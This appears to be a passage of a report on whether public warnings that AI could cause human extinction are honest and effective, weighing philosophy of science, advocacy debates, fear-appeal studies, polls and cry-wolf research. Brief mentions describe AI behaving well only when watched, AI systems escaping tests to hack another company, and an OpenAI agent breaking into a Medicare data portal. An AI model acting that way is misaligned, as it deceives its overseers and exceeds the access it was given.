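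Jeffrey's division of labour suits a democracy, and under it researchers would not have to guess how the public will react. But Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability is itself a judgement that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey denied that reporting a probability amounts to accepting a hypothesis about it. Whoever is right, the researcher still has to decide whether to volunteer her figure or wait to be asked, and she can predict that a newspaper will turn it into the headline "Scientist says AI could wipe out humanity".

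Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) strengthened Rudner's side by showing that scientists face the same problem long before they announce a conclusion. In one example, from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as healthy tissue makes it more likely that people will fall ill.

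The researcher's 5 per cent also depends on how she interprets doubtful cases, such as whether the attack on Hugging Face was a sign of dangerous aims or of bad engineering. If her most relaxed readings of the evidence give 2 per cent and her most worried ones give 12 per cent, she would tell people more by publishing that range and the judgements behind it than by repeating "5 per cent".

In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that the consequences of error may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not take the place of evidence. A researcher is right to check her figure three times because a false alarm would do harm. But if her figure is 5 per cent and she lowers it to 1 per cent to avoid scaring people, or raises it to 20 per cent to get attention, she has committed the appeal to consequences.

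### Schneider's double bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the problem in a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. As human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and heavy media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", he said, and he hoped that meant being both.

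Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence, as if Schneider had recommended exaggeration. He was describing a temptation and hoping that scientists could resist it. But the criticism has some basis, because he did speak of a balance, and someone who balances honesty against something else will presumably sometimes accept a little less honesty.

Schneider later complained about the selective quotation and offered two remedies. Scientists could look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. They could also write at several lengths, from newspaper articles to books, so that anyone who had heard the short version could look up the caveats, though this helps only people who read the longer versions.

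### Saying all of it

People who warn about AI have adopted quite different policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and whose president is Soares, chose to be blunt. Its communications manager writes in its 2024 communications strategy that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, save up its credibility and stay within the Overton window, the range of opinions that politicians consider respectable. MIRI rejected the advice and decided to tell "the truth as we know it".

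MIRI gives three reasons for stating its full view in public. First, many other groups already offer a diluted message in public while agreeing with MIRI in private, so somebody should say the rest. Second, audiences are tired of ordinary politics and notice when people are manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it thinks they will do so only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death.

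These reasons are mostly predictions about effects. MIRI says in its strategy that it speaks as it does because this has "the best chance of real success". Its policy of candour is therefore still open to arguments about consequences, and evidence that bluntness fails would count against it. Candour also shows only that speakers are sincere. MIRI believes that nothing short of a worldwide shutdown will prevent catastrophe, and it can say so honestly and still be far too confident.

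Soares made the case more personally in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks people notice a speaker's embarrassment, and that speakers who present the danger as an obvious, serious threat get a better hearing. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everybody out, perhaps starting within three years.

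Soares's main evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support a blunt message. They are weak evidence of how the general public would respond, since most people will never read the book.

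Soares also describes a disagreement with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had wanted the bill to mention extinction explicitly. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, while Soares concluded that politicians had seen it as an attack on a normal industry because nobody had told them plainly what it was for. He asks why supporters who really expected everyone to die would request annual reports. He concedes that he and his friend each took the same events as support for what they already thought. The friend was later surprised by how impressive the book's endorsements were, but pointed out that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

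### When silence counts as lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made a moral argument for candour in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accuse many people in AI safety of publicly endorsing milder measures while believing that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. Their main example of such a measure is responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying when it will predictably mislead people, and they argue that a person should be honest even if she thinks honesty makes catastrophe more likely. They also give practical reasons, above all that each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak.

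One reader objected that the word "lie" had been redefined to win the argument. Most people would call concealing a belief misleading, and some would call it dishonest, but few would call it a lie. It is also not dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can push for $15 because it might pass, as long as she does not hide her preference for $20.

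In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two men defines a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. A person can therefore lie by accident, or without saying anything false. He allows exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is, or to strangers who pry into your private life. This definition helps listeners decide whom to trust, but it is a harsh basis for blame because it counts people as liars even when they didn't intend to mislead anyone.

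A commenter on the 2023 essay gave a harder example. He had gathered that many people who work on AI policy in Washington argue for regulation by pointing to AI-designed biological weapons, although they worry more about AI taking control. He didn't consider this lying, because they do believe the weapons are a danger, but officials never hear what their advisers fear most. The commenter admitted that the advisers know Washington far better than he does and may be right that frankness would discredit them. He said they also worry that clumsy newcomers will make a good proposal look foolish before a more experienced group can present it.

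Another commenter recalled a Senate hearing where Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was asked how much risk human-level AI poses. Matheny answered that he did not know, that it was a really difficult question, and that tests and audits would help either way. The commenter suspected him of holding back, but someone else replied that calling "I don't know" a lie was a bit of a stretch. The reply seems right, because "I don't know" is the accurate answer for anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about these probabilities.

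The same person distinguished between telling the public about a risk and endorsing a remedy. He thought climate scientists had helped by saying that climate change was real, but that pressing them to call for an end to economic growth had done harm. A researcher can therefore be open about her 5 per cent estimate and still oppose a ban. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour. After moving to Washington, she found the words "lying" and "cowardice" a poor fit, though she still agreed that people who conceal their views make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

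*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) argues that people who join AI companies to make them safer, but would prefer a ban on human-level AI, should say so in public. Coxon came close to doing that a year later, although he left his job first.

### Choosing messages by their effects

Karnofsky considers how people are likely to react before choosing what to emphasise. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published on his blog Cold Takes in January 2023, he describes how a warning can go wrong. Suppose you tell a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. Your friend finds the part about power easier to understand, so he rushes to make sure his own country builds it first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several important cases but should not give details, so nobody else can check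 them.

He therefore distrusts messages that say only that powerful AI is coming soon, or only that AI is dangerous in some unspecified way. He would rather explain how an AI could turn against the people who built it, because that gives nobody a reason to win the race. He also wants people to know that an AI might behave well only while someone is watching. Otherwise they might conclude from a few years without incidents that the problem has gone away.

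Karnofsky applied the policy to his own essay series. He titled it "most important century" partly because a whole century sounds less exciting to the people he least wanted to attract. He raised the danger of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He accepted invitations to podcasts but did not seek them.

His policy is closer to MIRI's than it might look, because he selects among things he believes. In the heading of his list, he describes the messages he recommends as important, helpful "and right". Anyone who speaks for ten minutes about a large subject has to select, and it would be strange to do so without considering the audience. He also wants listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed conversation, which a slogan cannot achieve. The selection would become deceptive if he left out something that would change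 their minds. For example, a speaker can mislead people with true statements by mentioning only the dangers that support caution and never the diseases AI might cure.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" such development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

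Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called the letter the most important open letter in years and praised it for not spelling out the full threat. The omission let people with different estimates of the danger sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A letter that said so would have misrepresented his colleague Dean Ball, who wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary.

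Soares was glad that the letter existed but thought it much too soft, according to comments Mowshowitz reproduces. He found the letter's statement that a better future "is not guaranteed" an odd way to report that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it at once.

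Soares's best point is about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects readers will think of AI systems that break out of a test and hack another company, while many of the signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible, but says the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also prefers that wording, but thinks many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

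Fortune (2026) also found the language careful and slightly vague, but suggested a different reason, that the signatories may have been wary of a government that was already intervening. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay a release.

A joint letter can honestly contain only what its signatories agree on, so leaving out extinction does not make it a lie. The ambiguous phrase is harder to defend, at least for signatories who expected readers to take it in the milder sense. They could repair most of the damage by stating their views under their own names, as Gao did. Whether the letter influenced the government is a separate question.

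### What motives can show

Other critics doubt that the people giving the warning mean it. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic announcements a proven way for the AI industry to create hype and influence regulation, and says they terrorise the public. She was writing four days after Coxon resigned, and anxious readers had sent her many messages. Some reasonably asked what a company gains by telling people that it is working towards their extinction. The usual answer is that a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world attracts investors.

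Ball thinks that the technology companies exploited old stories about intelligent machines and promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can comprehend, and that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. If so, the people who give the warnings are sincere, and it is wrong to accuse them of cynical marketing. Ball says that the real counter-argument concerns framing, not probabilities. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how the news coverage decides who counts as an expert. This objection bears on the evidence, because a person who can train a language model does not necessarily know how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and journalists should not treat him as if he did.

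Some insiders also suspect the motives of people who give the warning. *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay Griffes (2019) shared on the EA Forum, observes that people who say others will soon build deadly AI also imply that they themselves deserve resources to build it first and safely.

Evidence about motives can reduce the weight of somebody's testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, and an insider is three times as likely to sound the alarm if it is real as he is if it isn't. His warning should raise her estimate to about 14 per cent. If she then learns that he would have said the same thing in either case, because his employer profits from it, she should go back to 5 per cent. She has no reason to go lower, because his warning isn't evidence that the danger is unreal.

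An explanation based on motives also has to fit what particular people did. Coxon resigned two months before his shares would have vested, so a wish to profit by promoting the company is a poor explanation of his behavior. He may have wanted fame, and he may be sincere but wrong. He also says that executives play down their fears in public. Critics who attribute every alarming statement to hype and every calm one to public relations can explain anything the companies say, so their theory can't help anyone find out whether AI is dangerous.

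None of this affects an argument that anyone can check. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist movement, which tries to reason carefully, and the effective altruist movement, which tries to do good efficiently. The habit, he says, is to string dubious assumptions together into a long chain of abstract reasoning. That criticism deserves an answer, because a conclusion that depends on ten doubtful steps is probably false. The remark about membership is irrelevant, since the chain would be just as weak if it came from people who had never met.

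Alexander accused Pinker of making personal attacks. Pinker denied it and said he had mainly contributed reasonable arguments. Alexander then replied to the arguments before turning to what he called "directly impugning your honor". He was right to address the two separately. If Pinker has been unfair to the people he criticises, he owes them an apology, but his doubts about superintelligence would still need an answer.

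## Whether alarm moves people to act, to despair or to look away

Advocates of alarm expect people who hear that AI may kill everyone to act, for example by writing to their representatives. Pinker expects them to decide that nothing they do matters, and other critics expect them to stop noticing the harm that AI already does. Researchers have tested parts of all three predictions, though many of the experiments concern smoking, disease and dangerous driving.

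### The survey Pinker cites

Pinker supports his claim about fatalism with a survey from early 2013. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports the answers of 2,073 members of an online panel, about 500 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Respondents estimated how likely it was that "our existing way of life" would end within 100 years, and how likely it was that humans would be wiped out. Fifty-four per cent put the chance of losing their way of life at 50 per cent or higher, and 24 per cent put the chance of extinction that high.

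Participants then read six statements about the future. Randle and Eckersley class two of them as nihilist, two as fundamentalist and two as activist. Participants could agree with as many as they liked.

| Statement (shortened) | Everyone who agreed | Those who put extinction below 50% | Those who put it at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 48% | 44% | 60% |
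| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 36% | 29% | 58% |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 35% | 31% | 47% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement for a better world | 68% | 69% | 65% |

Pinker is right that most people who expected their way of life to end agreed with the first statement, but the majority was only 52 per cent, and 42 per cent of the more hopeful respondents agreed with it too. He doesn't mention that 79 per cent of the same pessimists wanted to transform the world's way of life. Since 52 and 79 add up to 131, at least 31 per cent of them must have agreed with both statements, so people who want to look after their families in a grim future haven't necessarily given up on changing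 it.

The survey also gives little support to advocates of alarm. People who thought extinction likely were no more eager to transform the world than anyone else, and they were 16 percentage points more likely to agree that they should look after their own. They were also twice as likely to believe in a final conflict between good and evil, though some of them may expect extinction because their religion teaches it.

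Randle and Eckersley surveyed each person once and gave no one a warning, so their results cannot show what warnings do. If a person already feels that the world is falling apart, that feeling may lead them both to expect extinction and to withdraw from public life. The questions also covered every kind of threat, and AI was hardly a public concern in 2013. The findings are compatible with Pinker's theory but are weak evidence for it.

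In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres challenges Pinker's appeal to "collapse anxiety", the fear that civilisation may fall apart and nobody can prevent it. Pinker cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks this fear is part of the reason Americans are less happy than their prosperity would suggest. Torres could find no data behind this idea, and suggests that worry may get people to fly less, give money or vote for politicians who think beyond the next election. Fear of catastrophe led Torres to study existential risk, but someone who made a career of the subject is hardly typical of the public.

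Later research suggests that people's response depends on who they think is in control. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study of people who believe the world will end. Those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global dangers. This is mildly encouraging for advocates, because warnings about AI describe a disaster that people would bring on themselves. But the finding is a correlation, and supporting drastic action in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice.

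### Experiments with frightening messages

Experiments give better evidence than surveys because the researcher decides who hears the warning. Psychologists have spent decades testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe the harm people face if they ignore a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message while a comparison group saw a milder one or none.

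On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction. The effect size was 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), meaning that people who saw the messages scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect.

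Messages that also told people what they could do had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that did not. A leaflet about HIV, for example, can say that condoms greatly reduce the risk of infection and are easy to use every time. According to the usual explanation, a frightened person asks whether the recommended action would protect her and whether she could manage it. If she thinks the answer to both is yes, the fear gives her a reason to act. Otherwise she can still make herself feel better by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated.

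Some psychologists had predicted that frightening messages without this reassurance would make people less likely to follow the recommendation. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that these messages still helped, but less than messages with it. They found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear reliably made matters worse. The closest was an effect of −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning. That result came from only 18 samples and could easily be due to chance.

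In research on fear appeals, a message backfires when people move away from what it recommends. Alarm about AI could persuade everybody and still backfire in the more serious sense used in this report, for instance if voters demanded a law that made a catastrophe more likely, and no experiment on fear appeals can rule that out.

Making a message more frightening also helps only up to a point. In 21 samples where researchers compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the difference in effect was indistinguishable from zero (−0.05). If the same holds for AI, a campaigner who has already convinced people that the danger is serious gains nothing by describing the catastrophe in more detail.

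*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which opponents say that frightening messages make people defensive and succeed only in very rare cases. One difficulty is that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a frightening element, and about as many people got vaccinated either way.

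### A danger that no listener can avert

A frightened smoker can stop smoking, but people can't protect themselves from a superintelligent AI by changing their habits. They can vote, sign a petition or write to a legislator, but these will help only if many other people do the same. So the reassurance that roughly doubled the effect of health messages is hard to give honestly. Hubinger warned people of a serious danger, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, and gave them very little to do about it.

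Advocates of alarm can partly fix this by asking people to do something specific. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a lasting change, such as regular exercise. Signing a petition is also a one-time action. Campaigners can add that the heads of rival AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown within weeks of Coxon's resignation, so politicians and executives may be easier to persuade than they look.

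The pooled experiments include 13 samples on the environment and society, the category closest to AI. The effect in those samples was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true effect could be close to zero or larger than the overall average. Most of the evidence comes from students, for whom the effect was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for the general population. If willingness to sign a petition follows a bell curve and one person in ten would sign without any warning, an effect of 0.14 would raise the share who sign from 10 to about 13 per cent. That would be a lot of people in a large country, but a modest gain given that everyone else would be frightened too.

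*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw sets of four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked the existential risk messages better than most, that theme came fourth.

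Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so this result is inconvenient for their cause. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. But the test measured only which messages people preferred, so a warning about extinction could come last and still persuade more people than saying nothing would. Three messages are also very few to represent the whole subject, and the test took place in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's thread.

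Their explanation is less convincing than their data. They think people push away reminders of death, so a message as stark as "everyone dies" triggers a defence. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from that theory, known as terror management theory, and found no support for any of them. Messages that mentioned death still had a positive effect, both on the same day and more than two weeks later. Perhaps people ranked extinction last because they did not believe in it, or because they could not see how a petition would stop it. The difference matters to a campaigner, because better evidence might overcome disbelief and a more practical request might overcome helplessness.

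Warning about a risk that people care more about does not guarantee action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely thought of politics as the answer. They tended to assume it was up to them to retrain.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editorial called fearmongering about existential risks unconstructive. The editors also thought that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and regulation, according to an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI.

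Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that fear of extinction leads AI companies to neglect ordinary security precautions. People with this fear, he says, imagine an AI so clever that it can get past any security control. If they are right, security cannot save anyone, and the only hope is to give AI the right goals. His example is a break-in on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. He thinks ordinary precautions would have prevented it. OpenAI told the government only on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government says there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal health records.

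Some people at the companies do hold that belief. Korman quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote that anyone hoping to contain such systems through human ingenuity is "going to have a bad time". But Roon was talking about the long run. Someone who expects every safeguard to fail against a superintelligence can still want good safeguards on the systems of 2026, which Coxon and Hubinger both consider too weak to cause extinction. The Medicare case shows that OpenAI's precautions were poor, but ordinary haste would explain that equally well.

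The general argument also has several steps that could fail. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and people then began to worry about extinction because AI was developing so quickly. Even if the talk did increase investment, it need not have reduced concern about present harms. The essay grants, however, that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract people from those harms.

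### The PNAS experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening headlines have this effect on ordinary readers. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

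Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

Reading about extinction mostly did not lower people's ratings of bias, misinformation and job losses, though it should have if extinction crowded out concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The only result that supports the critics came from the second, where readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments,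 so a few striking results were likely by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the conventional threshold for significance. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make readers stop caring about AI's present harms. But the measure makes that result easier to get, because participants can give high ratings to extinction, bias and unemployment all at once. Newspapers and legislative committees have to choose between topics, because front-page space and hearings are limited. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

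Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, agrees that the experiments are evidence against the idea that such discussion distracts individuals. It says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators, which is where both *Nature* and Korman see the harm. Testing Korman's claim would require knowing whether companies that worry more about superintelligence spend less on ordinary security.

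### Polls before and after September 2026

Many Americans already feared extinction from AI before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

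Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, less than a week after the resignation. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate risk. The total of 63 per cent is up from 53 per cent, but this may not reflect a real rise in alarm, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That question is broader still, since people can be concerned about something they consider improbable.

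Comparisons over a longer period are more useful. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain the rise among liberals. Liberals may have heard them from people they trust more, or they may have come to distrust the technology companies for other reasons.

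The September polls do not suggest widespread despair. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that few of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI altogether and most preferred to slow it down. Fatalists would have little reason to want a pause or a slowdown. But telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes far less effort than campaigning for it, and respondents might have given the same answers in August.

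### Anxiety and private decisions

Fear of extinction is easy to confuse with fear for one's job. Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Among students, 60 per cent worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57 per cent felt daunted by the future. Students can have these worries without thinking about extinction. Among the public as a whole, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

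Fear of job loss and fear of extinction also tend to occur together. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. If a poll found that anxious people fear extinction, that would not prove the warnings had made them anxious, because they may already have been worried about their jobs.

Randle and Eckersley's survey suggests that fear of extinction has little to do with stress in daily life. Participants reported how often in the past month they had felt nervous, upset or unable to cope. The correlation between this stress and the belief that humans would be wiped out was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For worries about personal matters such as health, money and family, it was 0.46. Squaring these figures shows that about 2 per cent of the variation in stress goes with the belief in extinction and 21 per cent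 with personal worries. However, the figures are from 2013, and a danger that supposedly arrives by 2030 may weigh on people more than one spread over a century.

The frightened readers who wrote to Tenbarge after Coxon's resignation show that some people suffer distress, but people who write to a journalist about their fear are not representative of the public. SmarterArticles opens with an imagined reader who learns that AI may kill everyone and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. This doesn't show that she is indifferent, because giving up chatbots would not make her any safer.

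Someone who expects the world to end soon might leave university, stop saving for a pension or decide not to have children. If the warning were wrong, these decisions would do serious harm, and some would be hard to reverse. Figures on anxiety don't show how often this happens, because many people worry about the future and carry on as before. Asking people why they left university isn't enough either. A student who drops out because she expects AI to take the jobs she was training for might have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. To separate the effects of these two fears, researchers would have to ask the same people about both and follow what they do over several years.

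## Whether warnings that do not come true destroy trust

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop responding to warnings after earlier ones proved false. If it applies to AI, people who wrongly warn of extinction by 2030 may be ignored in 2035, when the danger could be greater. Most research on the effect concerns weather, because forecasters issue many warnings and record what happens next.

### Tornado warnings

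According to US National Weather Service records, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more in areas where the share was one standard deviation higher.

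Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of a tornado or a warning in their county, and asked how they had responded. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher cuts the odds that a person takes shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39 per cent.

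Yet the same people had hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65 per cent rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the counties. People's impressions of the frequency also did not predict what they did. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent without their noticing, so the counties may have differed in some other way, such as how threatening the storms usually looked. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so the study effectively compares 17 counties rather than 804 separate cases. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the result.

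A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, and a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. The two studies' results may differ because false alarms are so common in the region. The average ratio was about 87 per cent, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. If people stop responding once half of all warnings are false, a survey of places where nearly all are false would not detect the change. *Cry Wolf Effect?* also counted gathering supplies as protective action, whereas the link in the telephone survey was strongest for taking shelter.

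*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a regional survey in which people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they have done, but the survey suggests that errors can damage trust even without a detectable change in behaviour.

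Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they have recently done so, and as a result they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But he and Sutter had concluded in their study that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes. A researcher who keeps quiet about AI until she is certain makes a similar trade, but if she warns too late, she may not get another chance.

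### Experiments with icy roads

In the laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people experience. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students, advised by a computer program, play the role of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent.

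PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that when the program followed the best policy, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64 per cent). When it recommended salt more readily, 38 of 56 were false alarms (68 per cent). The 354 students trusted the second version less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called this a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size.

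The best possible advice was therefore wrong almost two times in three. Any good warning system will produce many false alarms when the precaution is a small burden and the disaster would do great harm, because a system that warned only when disaster was more likely would miss too many disasters. People find this hard to accept. In an earlier version of the game, students followed the program for only three nights on average before giving up on it.

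Lim and colleagues list the experiment among those that found no cry-wolf effect, although the researchers who ran it concluded that it did find one. The results give some support to both interpretations. Raising an already high false-alarm rate made students less compliant, but lowering it slightly did not make them significantly more compliant, and lowering it a lot led to worse decisions. The experiment tested only false-alarm rates from 53 to 68 per cent, so it doesn't show how people respond to a source that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

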